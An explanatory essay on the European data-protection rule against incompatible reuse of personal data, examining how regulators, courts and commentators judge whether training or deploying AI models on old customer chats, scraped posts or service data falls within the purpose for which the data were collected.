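# Deciding whether a new AI use falls within the original purpose of the data

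## The rule against incompatible reuse of personal data

Purpose limitation is a principle of European data protection law. It requires an organisation that collects information about people to decide what the information is for, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. The idea goes back to the early 1970s. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies and public bodies hold huge stores of messages, photographs and records that people gave them for everyday reasons, and this data is useful for building AI models.

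The binding text today is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It applies to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

### Who and what the rule covers

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, whom the law calls the data subject. The law still covers a dataset after customers' names are replaced with random numbers if someone could, with reasonable effort, work out who is who. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of a dataset limited to one company's employees, in which gender and hobbies together may be enough to identify a person.

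The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor processes the data on the controller's behalf. These roles depend on who makes the decisions in practice, even if the contract labels the parties differently. A company that keeps a backup of its customer records with a cloud provider remains the controller, even though the provider chooses the hardware and the security settings. If the provider began to decide which records to keep or whom to show them to, it would become a controller too. An AI developer that chooses to train a model on personal data is likewise a controller for that training.

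Processing means almost anything done with data, including storing, reading, combining and deleting it. Further processing is any processing after the data is collected.

Every act of processing also needs a legal basis, and the GDPR allows six: the data subject's consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests and rights override them. This requirement is separate from purpose limitation, though people often confuse the two. A shop's contract with a customer can be the legal basis for using her address to deliver her order, but it does not determine whether the shop may use the address for something else.

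A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers by running the program on many examples, and deployment means using the trained model on new data. Both stages can involve personal data, though often from different people. *AI Meets the GDPR* describes a model that learns to detect tax fraud from taxpayers' incomes, occupations and earlier returns. It is trained on the records of past taxpayers and then used on the returns of people being examined. With some models, an outsider can also deduce from the model's behaviour whether a particular person was in the training data.

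### The two halves of the rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", so they cannot gather data first and think of a reason afterwards. It also forbids further processing "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". It does not treat further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics as incompatible, provided the controller puts suitable safeguards in place.

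For other new purposes, Article 6(4) sets out a test with five factors that the controller must take into account. The test does not apply if the data subject has consented to the new processing or if a law that meets certain conditions provides for it.

### From "other" purposes to "incompatible" ones

The earliest version of the rule was stricter because it called for authorisation for any change of purpose. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted *Resolution (73) 22 on the protection of the privacy of individuals* in 1973. The resolution dealt with computer files in private hands and recommended that nobody use the information in them, without appropriate authorisation, for "purposes other than those for which it has been stored".

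The Council of Europe's *Draft resolution on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1973) gives the reasons for this rule in its notes. Storing data cost money, and the drafters feared that whoever held the data would look for new uses to recover the cost. They considered any purpose allowed unless it was explicitly forbidden, so they did not try to list acceptable purposes. They wanted to control later changes of purpose. They also used "authorisation" broadly, to cover the consent of the people involved, a licence from a controlling authority or a general permission in law.

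The Council of Europe's *Resolution (74) 29 on the protection of the privacy of individuals* (1974) covered the public sector, with particular attention to files on people's intimate lives and files that might lead to unfair discrimination. A public body could use such data for another purpose if a law explicitly permitted it, a competent authority granted an exception, or someone amended the rules of the data bank. The last condition looks loose, since the resolution did not require anyone to ask the people in the files.

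Both resolutions were only recommendations. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, bound the states that ratified it. It also changed the wording, requiring that data be "not used in a way incompatible with those purposes" for which they were stored. This appears to relax the rule considerably, from banning every unauthorised change of purpose to banning only some. Yet the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), in its commentary on this article, describes the provisions as "largely identical" to those of the two resolutions. The commentary rules out storing data for undefined purposes but does not define "incompatible".

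The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the undefined word "incompatible" and added the requirement that purposes be explicit. Member states implemented the directive through their own laws, which assessed compatibility differently, so the same reuse could be compatible in one country and incompatible in another. According to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), Belgium in certain cases asked what the data subject would reasonably expect, Germany and the Netherlands balanced interests, and the United Kingdom and Greece applied general principles such as fairness and transparency.

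When the European Commission proposed a single regulation in 2012, its draft would have let a controller process data for an incompatible purpose if it had a new legal basis other than its own legitimate interests. The Article 29 Working Party thought this would leave the rule against incompatible reuse with little effect. It asked the legislators to delete the clause and instead write into the law a list of factors for judging compatibility. They did much of this, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR contains a list very close to the one the Working Party proposed, along with exceptions for consent and for certain laws.

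The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced the position that member states' governments will take into negotiations on amending the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline AI training. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027, and that every line may change before the institutions agree.

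### What "incompatible" leaves open

The law allows personal data to be used for a new purpose, as long as that purpose is not incompatible with the original one. If a shop collects phone numbers to arrange deliveries and then calls customers to warn them about a contaminated product, it has changed the purpose, but few people would object. The Article 29 Working Party called the phrase "not incompatible" a "double negation" and took it as a sign that legislators wanted to leave some flexibility. This flexibility can help when society's expectations change after the data are collected, or when the data turn out to be very useful for something neither side had thought of.

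Article 5 does not say how different a new purpose can be before it becomes incompatible. A smaller uncertainty concerns doubtful cases. Read literally, Article 5 permits a use that is neither clearly compatible nor clearly incompatible, whereas recital 50, part of the explanatory preamble, allows processing for a new purpose "only where the processing is compatible" with the original one. The difference probably matters little in practice, because Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, and a controller that cannot explain why its new use is acceptable is in difficulty on either reading.

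Some writers have called for dropping the principle altogether. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) cites several of them, including Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova, who argue that big data will reach its potential only if organisations can repeatedly reuse data for different purposes. Biega and Finck reply that the principle still helps manage risk, and that many systems could run on much less data than they do. They point to research on personalised search in which each additional piece of information about users improved the results less than the one before.

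That evidence supports collecting less data more strongly than it supports limiting data to their original purpose. A company could train on a small sample of its records and still use them for a purpose that nobody in the sample had in mind. Biega and Finck also acknowledge that practitioners lack concrete guidelines, authorities enforce the law too little, and removing someone's data from a trained model is expensive.

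### The 2013 opinion and its vegetable boxes

Much of the existing guidance comes from the 2013 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU member states' data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced. The Working Party's opinions bind neither courts nor controllers, but *AI Meets the GDPR* classes guidance of this kind as "soft law" that often has quasi-legislative authority. This is not surprising, because the authorities that write the guidance also enforce the rules.

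The opinion is also limited because it interprets the 1995 Directive, which the GDPR repealed. Most of it still applies, since the wording of the principle barely changed and the factors in Article 6(4) follow those in the opinion, but the GDPR prevails where the two differ. For the Working Party, fresh consent could help to compensate for a change of purpose, while under the GDPR consent to the new processing removes the need for the compatibility test. The Working Party also insisted that a new use must both be compatible and have a legal basis. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible new use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection.

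The Article 29 Working Party showed how much analysis a case may need by imagining three scenarios for an online retailer that delivers a box of organic vegetables to a customer each week.

In the first case, the retailer uses the customer's address and bank details every week to deliver the box and take payment. This is further processing, because the Working Party applied that term to any processing after collection, even for the same purpose. But the use is obviously compatible and needs no further analysis.

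In the second, the retailer wants to use the customer's email address and past purchases to send her personalised offers for similar products, including its organic dairy range. It also wants to pass her name, contact details and purchase history to a business contact who has opened an organic butchery nearby. The retailer cannot assume that either use is compatible and has to analyse both. The answers may differ because only the second use sends her data outside the business.

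In the third example, the retailer installs software that detects whether a customer is using an Apple computer or a Windows PC, and gives Windows users bigger discounts. The Working Party offered this as a case of obvious incompatibility, which it described as a use that a reasonable person would find not only unexpected but also clearly inappropriate or otherwise objectionable. However, the example involves more than reuse, because the retailer also collects new information unfairly and keeps the scheme secret. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the objection would remain if the retailer had announced its pricing and used only data it already had.

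### The retailer's 400,000 chats

Suppose the vegetable-box retailer has grown and now holds 400,000 customer-support chats. Customers wrote in about missed deliveries, bruised tomatoes and refunds. Some also mentioned a coeliac diagnosis or a pregnancy, and others explained that they had lost a job and needed another week to pay. The retailer told them, in a line beside the chat window, that it uses messages "to answer your question and improve our service", but did not mention AI. A software company stores the chats on the retailer's instructions.

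The retailer also runs a chat assistant, an AI system that answers routine questions and too often gets the delivery days wrong. It now has three plans for the old chats:

- **Repair:** train its own assistant on them, so that it stops making these mistakes.
- **Sale:** train a customer-service model on them and sell that model to other firms.
- **Pricing:** infer from them which customers are ill, hard up or comfortably off, and set each customer's prices accordingly.

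In all three plans, the retailer is the controller, the customers are the data subjects and the software company is a processor, but the plans affect individual customers differently. The repair and sale plans use the chats as training examples and are not meant to produce a conclusion about the woman with the bruised tomatoes. The pricing plan runs a model over her own messages, and the result affects her bill.

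## Establishing what the original purpose was

To judge a new use, a controller first needs to know the purpose it had when it collected the data. The Article 29 Working Party inferred from the wording of the law that a controller must settle this purpose no later than the moment of collection. Later decisions do not change it. Suppose a shop collects addresses to deliver orders, trains a customer-profiling model on them, and then wants to train a second model on the same records. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) argues that the second model must be compatible with delivering the orders, and that compatibility with the profiling is not enough. Otherwise a company could move far from the original purpose in small steps.

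Somebody has to find the wording that applied when the data was collected, which may take some searching. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used an internet archive to recover 74 past versions of privacy policies from companies that offer large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. OpenAI alone had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025. If the vegetable-box retailer had reworded the line beside its chat window halfway through collecting the chats, the earlier and later ones could have different original purposes, and the retailer would have to sort them by date.

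### Specified and explicit purposes

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough for someone to tell which uses it covers. The Article 29 Working Party listed "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as descriptions that are usually too vague unless the controller adds more detail. A customer who reads "future research", for example, cannot tell whether it means a survey of delivery times or a study of customers' illnesses. Biega and Finck report that the Dutch data protection authority issued a cease-and-desist order against Google in 2014 because it found "the provision of the Google service" too vague. The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, since researchers often cannot fully identify their purpose when they collect the data.

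How much detail a notice needs depends on the situation. In one of the Working Party's examples, a boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers only needs to tell them that it will use their addresses for this. A large online retailer that analyses purchases to target advertisements across Europe has to explain much more, including the criteria it uses to profile people. Longer notices are not always better, because a legalistic one may contain more disclaimers than information. The Working Party recommended layered notices, which put the main points in a few plain sentences and link to the details.

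A purpose is explicit if the controller has expressed it so clearly that its staff, its processors, the authorities and the data subjects all understand it in the same way. A purpose known only to a product manager is not explicit, however specific it is. But the controller does not always have to spell everything out. When a local trader takes a customer's address to install a heating system and service it every year, both sides know what the address is for. If the trader also wants to send advertisements for its other services, it has to tell the customer. Likewise, a job applicant knows that an employer will read her CV to fill the current vacancy, but the employer must tell her if it also wants to use the CV in later recruitment rounds.

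A controller may also put several related operations under one umbrella purpose. For instance, verifying a claimant's identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records are all steps in deciding a claim for a social benefit. But the Working Party did not accept that a controller could use a broad purpose to justify operations only remotely related to the initial purpose.

The Working Party's example of a retail bank shows how specific a stated purpose might need to be. The bank's terms say it will use clients' data to provide the financial services they request, to tell them about other services, and to prevent fraud. The Working Party thought the first purpose was clear enough for most clients but the other two were too general. It also doubted that including those two in the terms gave the bank any more freedom to use the data.

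### When the notice is vague or wrong

The privacy notice is usually the best evidence of the original purpose, because the controller wrote and published it at the time. The Working Party called it the main indicator but not "an absolute reference". A notice may be too vague, contradict another document, fail to match what the company actually did, or obscure surprising terms with legal language. These defects don't let the controller pick the reading that suits it or treat a missing purpose as permission for everything. Whoever assesses the new use then has to reconstruct the purpose from the facts, and from what the people concerned would commonly have understood and reasonably expected given those facts.

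*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that, in nearly every case, secondary documents described practices that the main privacy policy did not disclose. Amazon's policy did not mention AI training, but a notice in its Nova chatbot told users that it might keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Someone who had read only the policy would have understood the purpose differently from someone who had seen the notice. Tao and colleagues found that the policies they collected were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and required college-level reading ability, so it seems unwise to assume that many users had read either the policy or the notice.

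Reconstructing the retailer's original purpose would start with the line beside the chat window, "to answer your question and improve our service", and the full privacy policy of the same date. The next step would be to establish why customers opened the chat at the time, what staff did with the messages, and what the retailer had instructed the software company to do with them. Suppose staff used the chats to resolve complaints, and a manager read a sample each month to find out which deliveries kept going wrong. A fair description of the original purpose would then be "dealing with customers' problems and correcting what causes them", which is narrower than the retailer's wording but wider than answering each message.

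The Working Party gave no procedure for reaching such a description, and two careful people could disagree about it. One might count a badly performing chat assistant among the causes of customers' problems, while the other might count only the packing and delivery of vegetables. The Working Party still preferred this kind of assessment to a formal comparison of texts, which it feared would encourage controllers to write their purposes more and more legalistically.

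### Scraped posts

Scraping means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. People whose posts are scraped have usually had no dealings with the company doing the scraping, so there is no notice between them to interpret. Data protection law still applies to published personal data, but it is less clear whose purpose counts. A developer might argue that it collected the posts to train a model, so training was the original purpose. Article 5 can be read that way, since it refers to the purposes of collection, but purpose limitation would then do very little to protect people who never had a chance to object. The developer would also still need a legal basis for the scraping.

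The Working Party wanted strictly enforced licences for records that public bodies release for reuse, if those records still contain personal data. The licences would bar anyone from using the records for purposes incompatible with the original one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) proposes a similar rule for American state privacy laws, under which companies could process publicly available data only for purposes compatible with the context in which the data were first disclosed.

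Under this approach, the developer has to work out the purpose from the setting: which site the post appeared on, who was likely to read it, and what the site told its users at the time. Someone who reviews a restaurant is writing for strangers, but someone who describes her symptoms on a patients' forum is mostly writing for other patients. Being able to access a page is weak evidence of what its author wanted. For example, OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared with others, and King and colleagues report that it removed the feature after a public backlash. With millions of posts, a developer can only judge purpose by type of site, and will misjudge what some authors wanted.

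### Whether "to improve our services" covers training

Developers often argue that they need no new purpose because their notice already mentioned improving the service. This is plausible if those words have their ordinary meaning, since a chat assistant that gets delivery days right is an improvement, and training on old chats is one way to achieve it.

Industry practice also gives the argument some support. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (September 2026) reported the same of most major chatbots, and ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reported that many AI companies say they train on users' conversations. Customers may therefore be less surprised by training than they once were. However, a common practice in 2026 is poor evidence of what somebody understood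 in 2021, and people who write to a greengrocer about bruised tomatoes may not think they are using an AI company's product.

"To improve our services" is hardly more specific than "improving users' experience", which the Working Party said was usually too vague. Biega and Finck ask whether improving a service can ever be a valid purpose if improving users' experience is not. They add that it is often unclear which data a company needs to improve its results, or whether it needs any.

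A company that intends to use data for training can also easily say so, as Amazon did by adding "including AI models" to its chatbot notice. A company that didn't mention training will struggle to show that everyone understood it to be included. Even mentioning it may not be enough. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that a reference to "model training" is specific enough, because people must be able to foresee the nature and extent of the processing. The UK regulator considers even "developing a generative AI model" too broad.

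The clause probably does not make training part of the original purpose for any of the retailer's three plans. The repair plan comes closest, especially if customers wrote to the retailer through its chat assistant. The sale plan would improve other firms' services, but the retailer promised to improve "our service". Customers would not see being charged according to their illnesses and bank balances as an improvement.

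If the retailer loses this argument, training counts as a new purpose. It can still be lawful, but the retailer has to justify it as compatible with the original purpose or on another ground that the GDPR allows.

### Purpose specification as a drafting exercise

Biega and Finck think that purpose specification does little to limit what companies do with data. In their example, "improving user experience" is too vague a purpose for a video streaming service, but the service would very likely pass if it wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" for the same processing. They also discuss a Belgian school that emailed parents without hiding their addresses from one another. The Belgian authority found a breach because the school did not need to share the addresses to inform parents. Biega and Finck wonder whether the school could have avoided that finding by adding networking between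 parents to its stated purposes. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which discusses the older Directive, contains a similar complaint that "cunningly phrased consent requests" can reduce the value of purpose limitation.

The Working Party's answer would be to reconstruct the original purpose. It wrote that a carefully crafted document from the controller's lawyers cannot legitimise processing for the purposes it describes if the document is misleading or its terms are unfair. Reconstruction helps when a notice obscures what a company is doing, but much less when a notice describes a very wide use honestly and precisely. If the retailer had told customers from the start that it would train a model on their chats and sell that model to other shops, there would be little to reconstruct. The purpose would still have to be legitimate, which rules out, for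 example, charging customers more because of their ethnicity, even if the shop announces it openly.

Reconstructing the original purpose also depends on somebody finding out what the company really does. Biega and Finck see virtually no means of checking whether companies' stated purposes match their practice. Their criticism therefore seems right about the requirement to specify a purpose, taken alone. They put more weight on the second half of the rule, because a company that has committed to a precise purpose must then keep to it. A company that collected an address for billing, for example, cannot use it to recommend things nearby.

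### Changing the terms afterwards

If a company's notice does not cover training, rewriting it should not change the purpose of data the company already holds, since that purpose dates from collection. The Working Party gives the example of a photo-sharing site that promised users it would share their photos only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later, the site emails users that it may use all uploaded photos for any purpose, including its own advertising, unless users remove them within 30 days. Users must click "I accept" to keep using the site.

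The Working Party considered the new use incompatible because it was unrelated to sharing photos with friends, it contradicted a specific assurance, and some of the pictures would be intimate or embarrassing. Users also had few other sites to move to, so the Working Party thought consent obtained in this way was unlikely to justify the change.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law if it began using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It cited its earlier cases against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" products, and a genetic testing company. It had accused both of rewriting their privacy policies to share existing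 customers' data more widely, without notice or consent. As the FTC described them, neither case was about AI training.

VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, citing a change Google had made in July 2023. In September 2025, King and colleagues counted only three FTC actions over the use of personal information to train AI. All three were from 2022 and 2023, and the companies had to delete both the data and their algorithms. King and colleagues knew of no action against a large developer of language models for privacy violations.

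Until August 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed training on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, only if the user had explicitly opted in. That month, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train on conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, if users allowed it. Business, government and education services were exempt. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would be asked in a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude. They could refuse and still use Claude, and could change their choice later. Anthropic would keep the data of users who agreed for five years, and of those who refused for 30 days.

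The change was to the default. The announcement described it as giving users a choice, but they already had one. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that training would now go ahead unless users disabled the setting. Anthropic might still process conversations from people who had opted out if the conversations were flagged for safety review or reported as feedback. Defaults matter because few people change them. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training.

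Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls Anthropic's change of terms "a quiet change". That seems a little unfair, since Anthropic used a pop-up and, according to Wheeler, also emailed its users. Unlike the photo-sharing site, Anthropic also left most old data alone, because the new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. For new chats, training was one of the stated purposes from the beginning, so the objection is to the default more than to any change of purpose.

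The original purpose is harder to establish when a user resumes an old chat. A user might write about her health in June, when Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who had opted in, and return to the conversation in November to ask another question. If the new terms then cover the whole conversation, as the announcement suggests, her June messages become training data under a setting that did not exist when she wrote them.

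## Describing the new use, and in whose terms

After establishing the original purpose, a controller has to describe the new use, and this step can decide the case. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a Hungarian case usually called Digi, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that compatibility has to be assessed only if the new purpose is not identical to the original one. If the purposes are identical, the controller can skip the compatibility test, which is where the law considers what data subjects expect and how the use affects them.

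A controller gains a good deal by describing a new use of data as a continuation of the original use, and this is hard to challenge because the description can often be truthful.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

Suppose a customer wrote to the vegetable-box retailer about bruised tomatoes, and an employee read her message and refunded her. The employee was answering a message, settling a complaint, dealing with customers' problems, looking after customers and helping to run a profitable shop. All of these descriptions are true, and each is broader than the one before.

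Whether the repair plan has the same purpose as the refund depends on how the retailer describes that purpose. If the purpose was to answer her message, training a chat assistant on it does not qualify. The training might qualify if the purpose was to deal with customers' problems, and it easily does if the purpose was to look after customers. If the purpose was to run a profitable shop, even the pricing plan qualifies. A broad enough description gives any two uses the same purpose, while a narrow enough one separates even delivering this week's box from delivering next week's, though nobody believes those are different purposes.

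*Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (Biega, 2023) gives an example from recommender systems, which suggest products or films. A company might use customers' data both to recommend products and to predict which product reviews are genuine. These two purposes are closely linked if everything that helps the system work counts as related. On a narrower view, even a company that already recommends films might need an assessment to recommend films from a new genre.

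Biega also tried to measure how close two purposes are, using 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. One method measured how many films two genres had in common, and the other measured whether people who liked one genre tended to like the other. Some results made sense, such as a strong link between drama and romance. But both methods also put children's films close to animation, and some adults without children would be surprised to get suggestions for children's films. Neither method gave a principled way to choose the score at which two purposes become compatible. Biega concluded that such figures can support a person's judgement but cannot replace it. They also don't solve the problem of generality, because somebody must first decide that genres are the right things to compare.

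### The developer's words and the data subject's

Developers usually describe a use by its technique, its dataset or the product it belongs to. They say they are fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular task), learning from support data, or improving the assistant. These descriptions are useful to the people doing the work, but the customer who wrote about her tomatoes wants to know who will learn what about her, and what will happen to her as a result.

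Published purposes often use the developer's vocabulary. Biega reproduces the online advertising industry's standard list of purposes for websites in Europe, which includes "Store and/or access information on a device". That is a technical operation, and a reader can't tell from it why anyone would perform it.

The same technique can serve very different purposes. The Article 29 Working Party imagined companies searching household electricity meter readings for unusual patterns. It thought the network operator could probably do this, with suitable precautions, to catch people who tamper with their meters, because preventing fraud is part of supplying and charging for electricity. But it considered the same search incompatible with the original purpose if the aim was to help the police find indoor cannabis farms. An engineer might describe both projects as detecting anomalies in meter data.

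Conversely, a task can stay the same while its effects change. A film service that replaces its algorithm is still recommending films, but the new algorithm may predict people's tastes with unsettling accuracy. Biega points out that merging two datasets or gaining many new users can have a similar effect. Predictions about people who no longer use a service can even improve because other people keep adding data. Biega would treat such changes as possible repurposing and have companies monitor for them continuously.

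That account of purpose seems too broad. Nearly every upgrade would count as a new purpose, and the law already has other rules, such as the fairness requirement, for a service that starts to behave badly. But Biega is right that an unchanged label is poor evidence that nothing has changed for the people concerned.

### Digi's test database

Digi was one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a server fault, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and did not delete the copy after testing. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people, and sent it a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the weakness, offered him a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach.

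The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, after finding that it had kept a large amount of identifiable data for nearly 18 months without any purpose. Digi challenged the decision before the Budapest High Court, which asked the CJEU whether purpose limitation allowed Digi to store customers' data in a second database at all.

Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and the authority had not questioned that collection. They disagreed about the purpose of the test database. Digi argued that the database was meant to guarantee access to subscribers' data until the errors were corrected, so its purpose was the same as the original one. The authority argued that it was meant for running tests and correcting errors, which was a different purpose.

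Both descriptions were accurate. Digi copied the records to run tests, ran the tests to correct errors, and corrected the errors to keep providing the service its customers paid for. Digi described the database by the end of this chain, and the authority described it by the middle. It could also have been described by the beginning, as copying records to another database, which would have made it sound unrelated to any customer's contract.

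The CJEU left it to the Budapest court to determine both purposes, because in such proceedings it interprets EU law and does not find facts. But according to the Budapest court's account, Digi had created the database to carry out tests and correct errors, so the CJEU told that court to assess compatibility in the light of those purposes, thereby adopting the authority's description.

This did little to weaken Digi's case on compatibility. The CJEU required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the further processing. It found a specific link because errors in the subscriber database could damage the service customers had contracted for, and it added that the testing did not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing,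 although the Budapest court still had to check this.

*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a later commentary on the case by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls testing the "immediate purpose" of the database and separates it from the original purpose that the testing promoted. On that basis, Bird & Bird describes the database as compatible. This distinction is helpful because it allows a use to serve the original purpose and still have a purpose of its own.

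The description mattered more for how long Digi could keep the copy. Digi might have argued for keeping a copy made to perform contracts as long as those customers stayed, but it had to delete a copy made to correct errors once it had corrected them. The CJEU ruled that Digi could keep the data no longer than the tests and corrections required, and that it made no difference whether Digi had forgotten to delete them. A broad description can therefore help a controller keep data longer, as well as pass the compatibility test more easily.

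### Comparing the substance of two purposes

The CJEU did not explain how to choose between two true descriptions. The Working Party had gone further in 2013 by distinguishing formal from substantive assessment. In a formal assessment, someone checks whether the wording of the original purpose covers the new use, expressly or by implication. In a substantive assessment, they look beyond the wording to how people understand both purposes, or should understand them, in the circumstances. The Working Party acknowledged that the formal method can seem more objective, but considered the substantive one more flexible and better at protecting people.

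Two of its examples, both about loyalty cards, show how much the methods can differ. A department store analyses its customers' purchases to predict which women are pregnant, and by how many months, and sends them suitable offers. Its online terms mention only that it may use card data "for marketing purposes", including special offers and discount coupons. Pregnancy-related advertisements keep arriving at one family's home and make the father suspicious. He finds out that his teenage daughter is three months pregnant, and he complains.

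In the other example, a chain of gardening shops analyses its customers' purchases and sends one customer an offer of 30% off a new lawnmower, just as her old one starts having problems. She had chosen to receive personalised discounts.

Both shops marketed to customers by sending personalised offers based on past purchases. On a formal comparison, the department store's use matched its terms fairly well, because they mentioned special offers and coupons, which is what it sent. The Working Party nevertheless found a strong indication that the pregnancy predictions were incompatible, and thought the lawnmower offer much less problematic.

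The shops differed in openness as well as in what they inferred. The gardening chain let customers refuse profiling and still keep their basic 10% discount. It also published an article explaining how it calculated offers, which some customers used to trick the system into giving them better ones. The department store told its customers almost nothing. The Working Party called the algorithm's "unexpected, uncanny ability" to predict pregnancy the most striking element of the case, but it also gave weight to the lack of transparency and consent. The examples do not show how the Working Party would have treated a shop that predicted pregnancies openly, or one that timed its lawnmower offers in secret.

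"Marketing" was too broad a description to be useful. It covered both a shop reminding a customer that her mower is getting old and a shop working out that she is pregnant and writing to her parents' address, and she would never confuse the two.

A narrower description may still hide an important difference. In another of the Working Party's examples, a government department offers a woman a job subject to a medical examination by an outside provider, and she fails it. Two years later, a second department offers her a job, but turns her down after getting the old result from the provider under an informal arrangement she was not told about.

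Both departments used the medical result to judge whether the candidate was fit for government work, which is a fairly specific purpose. The Working Party accepted that the purposes were somewhat similar but still distinguished them, because the departments recruited separately and a reasonable person would not expect to lose a job over an examination she had failed two years earlier for a different job elsewhere. The Working Party suggested that the departments could share only favourable results, with the candidate's informed consent. They would still be using old medical results to check fitness for work, but an old result could spare a candidate an examination and could not lead to her losing a job.

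A critic could say that the Working Party had stopped comparing purposes in this example and simply objected to the result. This is partly right, because if the consequences for the candidate help determine whether two purposes are the same, the question of sameness starts to merge with the question of compatibility. But if the consequences play no part in that decision, whether anyone looks at them at all will depend on the wording of a phrase like "pre-employment medical checks".

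### How regulators divide AI work into purposes

An AI project has several stages, including gathering data, training a model, building a product around it and using the product. A controller can describe these stages separately or together, and regulators have given different advice about which it should do.

In February 2024 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that developing a generative AI model and developing an application based on it are different purposes, even if one company does both. It treated gathering data from the web as a further purpose. One reason for separating them is that the same model can support many products, such as a tool for answering customers' emails and another for drafting contracts. The law firm BTO (2023) reports a similar example from the ICO's general guidance on AI, in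 which a facial recognition system could be used to prevent crime, check people's identity or tag friends on a social network. The ICO also argued that a developer who treats the stages as one purpose cannot work out which data each stage needs, or explain the use properly to the people concerned.

In December 2024 the ICO (2024) reported the results of its consultation and kept this position. Twelve of the 16 people and organisations that answered its survey on purpose limitation agreed with its analysis. Technology trade bodies objected that development and deployment are cyclical, because some models keep learning while people use them. The objection is fair for those models, but it may only mean that one activity has two purposes at once. Only one respondent to this part of the consultation identified as a member of the public, so the people whose data train these models had little direct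 say.

The position appears to be current. The ICO's *How do we ensure lawfulness in AI?* also tells organisations to separate each distinct operation and identify its purpose. The ICO's *Compatibility and the reuse of personal information* (2026), published in March, gives only a general account of what counts as a new purpose, which does not deal with AI. A statutory code of practice on AI could change the position, but Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the code was not expected to take effect until 2027.

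The French regulator, the CNIL, first asks whether the developer already knows what the system will be used for. If the developer is building the system for one particular use, the purpose of development follows from the purpose of deployment. The CNIL's example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains carrying passengers to train a system that measures how busy the trains are at stations. If measuring crowds is a proper purpose for the finished system, it is also a proper purpose for the training. The organisation must still check separately that development and deployment each meet its other obligations, such as having a legal basis and informing people.

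For general-purpose models, the CNIL expects the developer to state both the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. It would reject "development of a generative AI model" because this mentions no capabilities. It would accept the development of a voice recognition model if the developer added that the model can tell who is speaking, in which language, and roughly what the speaker's age and gender are. This is more informative, but it still describes the model in the developer's terms. Someone whose voice is in the training data learns what the model can do, but not whether a bank will use it to check callers or an employer will use it to identify an anonymous complainant. It would help if developers also stated the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and, as far as possible, the conditions of use, as the CNIL recommends.

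The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a more flexible position in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under paragraph 64, development and deployment "may constitute the same or different processing activities", so the first step is to identify the activity in question. Even if the developer does not yet know exactly how the model will be used, some of the context should already be clear, and the EDPB wants that context to inform the purpose of development. Supervisory authorities should expect details such as the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer will use it internally or sell it, and whether it is mainly for research or commercial use.

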